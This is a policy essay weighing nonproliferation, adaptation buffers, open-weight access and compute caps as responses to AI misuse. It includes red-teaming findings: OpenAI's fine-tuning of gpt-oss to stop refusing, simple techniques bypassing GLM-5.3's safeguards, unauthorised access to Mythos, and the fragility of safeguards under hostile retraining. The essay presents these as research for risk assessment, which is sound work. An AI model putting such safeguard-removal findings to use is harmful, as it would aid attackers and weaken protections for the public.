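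Supporters of nonproliferation disagree about China. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from it, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-control bills he supports. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to stop chip smuggling into China, but they need Beijing's help to keep capabilities from terrorists. The first aim makes the second harder to achieve, because a government under an embargo has less reason to help enforce its rival's controls.

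### What developers hold back now

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

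Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, partly to make the weights harder to steal, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Shares in the company, which had listed on the stock market that month, rose about 7% after the news, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

These are one company's choices, and it can withdraw them. But the US government now restricts releases too. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement is in effect what the Trump administration already does. The administration has also used export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality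 in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The episode showed that a government can quickly cut off access to a closed model, but also that people the order does not cover can lose access when a company does not know who its users are.

### The nuclear record

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb.

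Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, which encourages supporters of nonproliferation, but policy explains only part of the difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Some countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

The scarcity of fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature. Within about three years they had a design that experts judged workable. A country with competent physicists could evidently acquire the knowledge, but it still needed the fissile material.

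Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. Every bomb needs its own supply, but running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip controls can therefore limit who creates a dangerous capability, but they do much less to limit who uses it after the model is leaked or released.

Treaties let governments check on one another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The system had failures. Iraq ran a secret programme while a member, North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

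No comparable treaty on AI exists, and one would be harder to enforce. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the company's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Both claims can be true, because a satellite image of a building does not show what the chips inside are computing.

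American security guarantees gave Japan, South Korea and West Germany less reason to build nuclear weapons, and the United States used its influence as protector to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. In AI, a leading state might similarly offer its allies access to hosted models if they agreed not to publish dangerous ones of their own. Such arrangements would not influence a cult or a lone attacker, because they offer nothing that these actors want.

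The part of the nuclear record most relevant to small actors is how governments guarded material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, although the two countries had been enemies for decades. The United States did this out of self-interest, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. The precedent supports their claim that rivals can cooperate against third parties, but it offers less support for the hope that rivals could contain a file as they contained uranium.

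### Objections and replies

Whoever restricts a capability also decides who may have it, and critics fear the power this gives to a few companies and governments. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, describes open models as one of the few checks on that power. The June order is an example of what critics fear, since a letter from one government caused customers in every country to lose two models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in restrictions, because they sell access to closed models and a rule against open release would burden their competitors.

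Supporters answer that the restriction should be narrow. Restricting only models capable of dangerous virology would leave most models open, and vetted researchers could still use the restricted ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose a single national project to build superintelligence, because they expect it to provoke sabotage or war. These proposals would limit the concentration of power but not remove it, because someone must still set the threshold and vet the researchers. The companies' financial interest is a good reason not to give them either task.

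Another objection is that controls come too late because software is easy to copy. The February essay makes this point about open models, although its author opposes regulating them today and wants people to look for alternatives first. Supporters of nonproliferation see easy copying as a reason for controls. They accept that nobody can recall the models already public, but each new capability starts with one or a few developers, and copies can spread only after somebody lets the first one out.

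That reply holds only if every developer near the threshold withholds its model, and one uncooperative country could defeat the policy. The seven Chinese developers that Remler examines release their models with open weights, often at prices meant to undercut American competitors. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Tighter chip controls might widen the gap, although the February essay cites political scientist Jennifer Lind's argument that earlier controls spurred Chinese innovation.

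Beijing could prevent such releases if it wanted to. According to Remler, developers must register public AI products and pass a security assessment before deployment, and the authorities can demand access to a model's parameters. The government uses these powers mainly for political control, and it is eager for Chinese AI to spread abroad. But an engineered pandemic would threaten China as much as anyone, and Washington and Beijing have had some contact on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a new hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

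Without Chinese cooperation, American restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by roughly the length of the US lead. In the invented example, a one-year delay lowers the ten-year risk posed by small actors only from 63% to 59%. Any larger benefit would depend on what governments and defenders do during that year.

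## The case for slowing the spread and using the time

Some researchers think preparation should be the main aim of policy. They expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available whatever governments do, so they want to delay this and use the time to protect the likely targets.

### Why a fixed capability gets harder to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for restriction. She agrees that AI may make devastating attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them. She rejects only Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's conclusion that the world must indefinitely prevent the spread of models capable of aiding such attacks.

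Toner's argument depends on whether a policy has a "frontier target" or a "fixed-capability target". A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. These need enormous computing clusters, so a government has only a few organisations to watch. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first developer to reach that level may spend heavily, but the cost then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Preventing terrorist misuse means controlling a fixed capability, so the number of people to watch keeps growing.

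Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Many advocates of open models end the argument there, but Toner objects that the danger remains even if restriction fails. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a leading model first showing a capability and cheap versions arriving. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an August 2026 open letter called this the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

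Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open release and by improving forecasting so that defenders learn earlier what is coming. She also supports export controls aimed at frontier clusters. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own view. She disagrees mainly with those who want permanent barriers.

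### Where the warning comes from

A buffer exists only if responsible developers reach a capability before hostile actors do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they usually should. Compute efficiency is the performance that a developer gets for each dollar spent on computing for training. If i is the amount spent, then

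performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends roughly account for this fall. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost every six and a half months, which reduces it by a factor of about 160 in four years.

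Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so the largest investors can go further than before (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous capability appears only above a level of performance that nobody can yet afford. The largest investor crosses that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has a much stronger model, which it may be able to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period", and they want governments to require large developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

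The warning can fail. A developer that tests poorly may learn of a capability only after releasing the model. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. And where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, smaller developers catch up with the leaders.

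Falling costs alone would leave a fairly long buffer. If a model cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every six and a half months, the cost would take more than three and a half years to fall to $1 million. The AI Security Institute estimates that the buffer for cyber capabilities is four to seven months. It is much shorter because well-funded developers publish their weights. The length of the buffer therefore depends far more on decisions about open release than on the budgets of small actors.

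### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding how to use the time gained by slowing the spread. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation measures act on the first two steps. Adaptation measures act on the other three, once the capability has spread, much as flood defences limit the damage from a warmer climate.

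Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, so in the formula for a single holder's risk it mainly lowers the attempt rate a. Defence reduces the initial harm, so it lowers the success rate s. Remedy limits what follows from that harm, so it lowers g, the chance that a successful attack becomes a global catastrophe. The table's phishing and infrastructure examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and its pathogen examples apply their framework to measures that Toner suggests.

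| Stage | Phishing emails to a company's staff | Attack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff contact details harder to find | Detect intruders early and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and patch flaws | Hand out stockpiled protective equipment |
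| Remedy | Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Produce vaccines and antivirals quickly |

Most of these measures work regardless of how the attacker got the capability. Attackers can't exploit a patched flaw, whether they have a stolen model, a published one or only their own skill. Restrictions on open release, by contrast, don't prevent theft.

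### The buffer as arithmetic

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a capability reaches open-weight models five months after it first appears in a closed one, and defenders need nine months to protect the main targets. If they start at once, the targets are exposed for four months. In general,

months exposed = months of work + months lost before starting − lag,

or zero if the result is negative.

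| Change | Lag | Work | Late start | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Add two months to the lag | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove three months from the work | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0, with one month to spare |
| Defenders hear two months late | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

An extra month to prepare is equally useful to defenders however they gain it, so the sensible policy is to gain time in the ways that do the least harm. Telling defenders promptly about a new capability may have almost no downside, while delaying a model's release keeps it from legitimate users.

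The danger during the exposed months depends on how attackers choose targets. If protection advances evenly over the nine months, four-ninths of the targets are still unprotected when the capability becomes public, and the last one is protected four months later. Over those four months, an attacker who picks at random will find an unprotected target less than a quarter of the time on average, but an attacker who searches for one can find it until the end. The slowest organisations matter most because skilled attackers will look for them.

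Capabilities also arrive one after another. Suppose a new one appears every six months, hostile actors obtain it five months later, and the same people must spend nine months defending against each. The first leaves targets exposed for four months, the second for seven and the third for ten. A longer lag would shorten each period, but the periods would still grow. If defenders cut the work to six months, each exposure would last one month. When progress is fast, quicker defence therefore helps more than a one-off delay. Toner concedes that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm her approach.

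### A finding that two companies withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had independently found weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not the code, so users have to switch to other methods. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

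The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies issued a public warning, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. The head of Cloudflare, another of the eight, said the company had received a briefing (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its US partner through classified channels and called the discovery new and valid (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

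Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither company nor the US government has named the affected algorithms or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them, according to Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Those attacks affected no production systems, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

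Organisations are supposed to use the time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The NSA wants operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove unapproved encryption, and to use stronger versions of established methods where they cannot yet upgrade. It also wants them to be able to swap algorithms easily, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The NCSC has called for urgent action in Britain. An executive order from June had given US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

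The two companies are also trying to lengthen the lag. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the buffer is long enough, because nobody knows when another laboratory will make the same discovery. The warning may bring that date closer, because rivals will learn from it that there is something to find. But without a warning, few organisations would hurry to replace encryption that seems to work. It is already too late to protect some data. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and a new algorithm cannot protect the copies they already have.

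### Whether the time will be enough, and who gains from it

Biology is the hardest case for this approach. If a vaccine factory takes 36 months to build and hostile actors get the capability after a lag of five months, people are exposed for 31 months. Doubling the lag to ten months still leaves 26. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. If biological capabilities spread as quickly as cyber capabilities, that buffer has probably ended.

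Supporters can reply that governments can do much of the work before any model makes it urgent, including stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and developing broad-spectrum antivirals. Attackers also still face practical obstacles in the laboratory. These are good reasons to start now, but a short buffer isn't enough for measures that take years. Pilz and colleagues say governments should prepare to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers, so their position on biology is close to nonproliferation.

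Critics also doubt that people will use the time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Organisations may lack money, staff or a reason to act before their competitors do. In November 2026 Britain's cyber chief predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses, which they had years to fix.

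A specific warning can lead organizations to act faster, as the new migration dates at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. But these are rich companies with expert staff, and so far they have only announced a schedule. A water utility with old equipment would be a better test of whether warnings work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing addresses part of this problem. It gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model, which reduces the work of finding flaws.

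A secret head start also gives power to whoever has it. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could exploit a weakness that others have not yet fixed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares its efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy also harms outsiders when they know only that something is wrong. Johnson describes a week of rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

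Publishing the methods at once would have given every attacker the same advantage before defenders could respond, but the case for secrecy weakens as organisations finish migrating. The NSA's advice is also public, so foreign governments and companies can follow it, which reduces whatever advantage the agency has. Researchers who find software flaws often set a publication date when they notify the vendor, which limits how long anyone can benefit from the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a publication date.

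## The case for open access and stronger defences

Supporters of open access agree with Toner that society has to prepare for dangerous capabilities, but they put much less weight on withholding models. They think restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at best and give too much power to the companies and governments that impose them. They would rather protect what attackers would target.

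### Why a model cannot judge a request

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology whose risks society can manage much as it has managed the risks of others. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model usually lacks.

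Their example is a phishing attack on a company's employee. The attacker gathers personal details from social media, picks a target, has a model write an email that tricks the target into revealing a password, and then uses the password. The model has no way to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, because only the attacker's software connects the steps. Safeguards strict enough to stop this attacker would block many honest users, and looser ones would miss the attack. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, but that would create a store of personal data that someone could steal.

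Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong "downstream" of the model, where the attack happens. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and checks on purchases of dangerous materials work no matter how the attacker got help, as do Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation measures. Narayanan and Kapoor still want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals slow down casual attackers.

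Phishing is an unusually good example for their argument because a harmful request and a harmless one can be identical. A request for help in making a virus more contagious has far fewer innocent explanations, so refusing it turns away fewer legitimate users. A company that hosts a model also has more information than the model does, because it can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. Attackers can respond by splitting the work between several accounts or models.

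### Single points of failure and concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider nonproliferation brittle. If safety depends on keeping a capability inside a few companies, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy, and people who relied on it will have neglected other defences. Restriction also leaves more products running on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all of those products. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a precedent.

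Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the political drawbacks of nonproliferation in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into private communications, because it feared that criminals would use encryption. Courts and later administrations undid these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI controls to escalate in a similar way. They argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed models, and then the next dual-use technology. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where the restrictions would stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's capability thresholds are a partial answer, although a later government could lower them.

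Closed access concentrates power even if no government intervenes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, and many people now get information through such models. Anyone can change the behaviour of an open-weight model, and outside researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model can refuse researchers access or retire the version they were studying.

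The companies that would gain from restrictions have reportedly asked for them. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

However, open weights spread power only to a limited extent. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred advanced chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day. Publishing such a model would mostly empower companies, universities and governments. The cost would also keep it from most amateur attackers, at least until someone made a smaller version or rented out access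 to a copy.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience, which means the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. It includes preparation before an attack as well as recovery afterwards. They propose four kinds of policy:

- Protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press.
- Build the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and making developers disclose more.
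- Set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI.
- Promote competition and open models, and divide oversight among several regulators.

They expect the first three to help however AI develops. The fourth is a gamble, because open models would make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone built one. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

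Advocates of open access draw their evidence mainly from cybersecurity. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could take down leading websites. Society responded with better browsers, faster patching and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) rather than restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. They are free to download, and defenders now rely on them.

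This history shows that defenders can adapt to a technology that anyone can use, but attackers had the advantage for a time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this could happen again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. A resilience programme needs legislation, funding and cooperation from thousands of organisations, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by order. Such a programme avoids a single point of failure, but many of its parts could be weak at the same time.

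In practice, their position is close to Toner's. They say restrictions might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They disagree with Toner about whether a delay of a few months is worth the power a government needs to enforce it.

### Favouring defensive technology

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes developing technology quickly but favouring tools that protect people over tools that harm them, without giving more power to a central authority. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

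Buterin argues that every part of this combination is necessary. Without the preference for defence, attackers keep the advantage, and the result is either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. Without decentralisation, central authorities can themselves become the danger. His example is COVID-19, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. Without acceleration, society loses the benefits of new technology, and whoever secretly breaks the rules gets ahead.

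Biology best illustrates how stronger defences could work. Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. In his scenario, sewage monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks, and most buildings filter their air. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update pocket devices to detect it. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out within two months. These defences work even if nobody knows who made the virus or which model helped, but they require equipment that few buildings have today.

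To discourage misuse in the meantime, Buterin favours legal liability, starting with the people who use AI. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so developers and companies that offer AI services would share the liability. Buterin would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give a power company or laboratory with neglected security a reason to fix it, although one with little money might go bankrupt after an attack without having made any improvements.

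### How to measure what a release adds

A developer still has to decide whether to publish a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues offer a procedure for estimating its marginal risk, with six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk: what those people can already do with a search engine, other software or a closed model.
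3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of how much the open model adds to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition, including by using the model themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

The added risk from open models varies with the kind of misuse. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to build. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies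 incomplete.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI published an example of the evidence for such a judgement with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested it.

They considered a technically skilled attacker with at least $1 million of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch. To represent the existing risk, they chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards.

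The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which barely affected its other abilities. For biology, they then gave it specialist data and practice in searching the web. The modified model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

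For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the modified model on 264 hacking puzzles, which hardly improved its score on professional-level ones. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every exercise unless the researchers gave it hints. The modified model failed mostly because it managed time and tools badly, and extra hacking training did little to fix that.

A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below this threshold, and the modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

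Some of the study's choices exaggerate the risk and others understate it. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous in comparison than it was. But treating o3 as an equal baseline ignores the fact that OpenAI can ban an attacker from o3 but cannot take back gpt-oss. The training data was small and included no real undiscovered software flaws, so a determined attacker might have achieved more. The researchers also skipped steps 3 and 5 of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, which assess existing defences and how easily new ones could deal with the added risk.

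Open-weight models have since passed that level. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can build complete cyber exploits without human help. In its tests at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The gpt-oss result therefore cannot justify publishing a model today.

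### Open models as a counterweight

Lambert argues that such releases also help defenders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he says open models provide balance between attackers and defenders, although he is less sure than before that an open model as capable as Mythos would have done limited harm. He thinks attackers will get powerful tools one way or another, so defenders should not have to wait for a company to admit them to a private programme. In his April essay, he calls it untenable to rely on one private company for the security of the world's essential infrastructure. He also expects that if one country banned open models, another would become the centre of the technology.

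The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers avoid closed models because the developers watch for abuse, so limits on those models mainly hurt defenders. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe accepts that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but he worries more about hospitals and companies letting Chinese models run commands on their servers.

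Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that some attackers use closed models, though these may be the less careful ones. A private programme also doesn't guarantee that only defenders get in. According to Interconnects, members of a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its most restricted phase. This weakens the case for trusting closed services, but Anthropic could still shut the intruders out.

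In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable* (2025), Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of what both sides say. Open-weight models spread power and make a great deal of safety research possible. But Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had explicitly modified to remove safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material, reports that offenders prefer open models for making such images because nobody can monitor a private computer.

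Casper's response is to make open models harder to misuse. Filtering the training data is the most promising method so far. Safeguards that developers add later usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, and a couple of hundred at best. The attacker in OpenAI's study could run far more steps than that.

### Small risks that add up

Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can add up, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success, and each month a new open model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. Each release looks minor, but the chance reaches about 3% after a year and 10% after two.

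Supporters of open access can reply that defences improve too. If better defences cut each attacker's chance of success by a tenth every month, the overall risk could end the year slightly lower than it began, even if capabilities spread to more attackers. This reply is convincing only if someone measures both trends. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes retesting a released model when specified changes occur, since users may improve it or find new ways around its safeguards. Retesting would reveal a growing danger, but the developer still could not withdraw the model.

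The moving baseline also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. Once one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, every later developer can truthfully say that a similar one adds little, and withholding it may indeed achieve little by then. The best remedy is to examine the first release most closely. The 2026 framework reserves its most intensive testing for open models that would exceed the best closed ones, but this leaves out a model that only matches a closed one yet is far ahead of any existing open model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for that case by letting assessors compare an open release with a restricted release of the same model. They also say that their procedure cannot settle a decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits or cover unknown dangers.

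Some harms have no adequate downstream defence yet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controls on dangerous materials work against bioterrorists whether or not AI helped them. But those controls may have to become much stricter if AI increases the number of capable attackers. If checks stop 90% of attempts, one in ten attempts gets through. If there are a hundred attempts, the checks would have to stop 99% of them to let only one through.

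If defences are not ready in time and liability proves too weak, Buterin's fallback is to fit large-scale AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. By withholding their signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. This would give a few institutions the kind of central power that d/acc is meant to avoid, although they could only stop all the hardware at once, not just a rival's. Buterin would exempt consumer devices, so people could still run any published model small enough to use at home.

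## The case for not creating such capabilities, or policing them worldwide

Buterin would limit the world's computing only as a last resort, if defences failed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want governments to limit it before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive if a technology of mass destruction already existed and anyone could use it, and his answer may require watching everyone on Earth.

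### Stopping a capability before it exists

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that governments could keep dangerous models from spreading by preventing anyone from training them. They expect that controlling a dangerous model that already exists would be much more invasive, and perhaps impossible.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty based on this reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They mainly fear that people would lose control of it, but they also expect a halt to its development to reduce misuse by terrorists.

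Advocates of international controls would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the computing used in training, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already done. The limits are measured in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule |
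|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model with fewer than 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

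The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. Few individuals would exceed the limit on chips, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient or improves AI chips. They could exempt medical tools, self-driving cars and other narrow applications.

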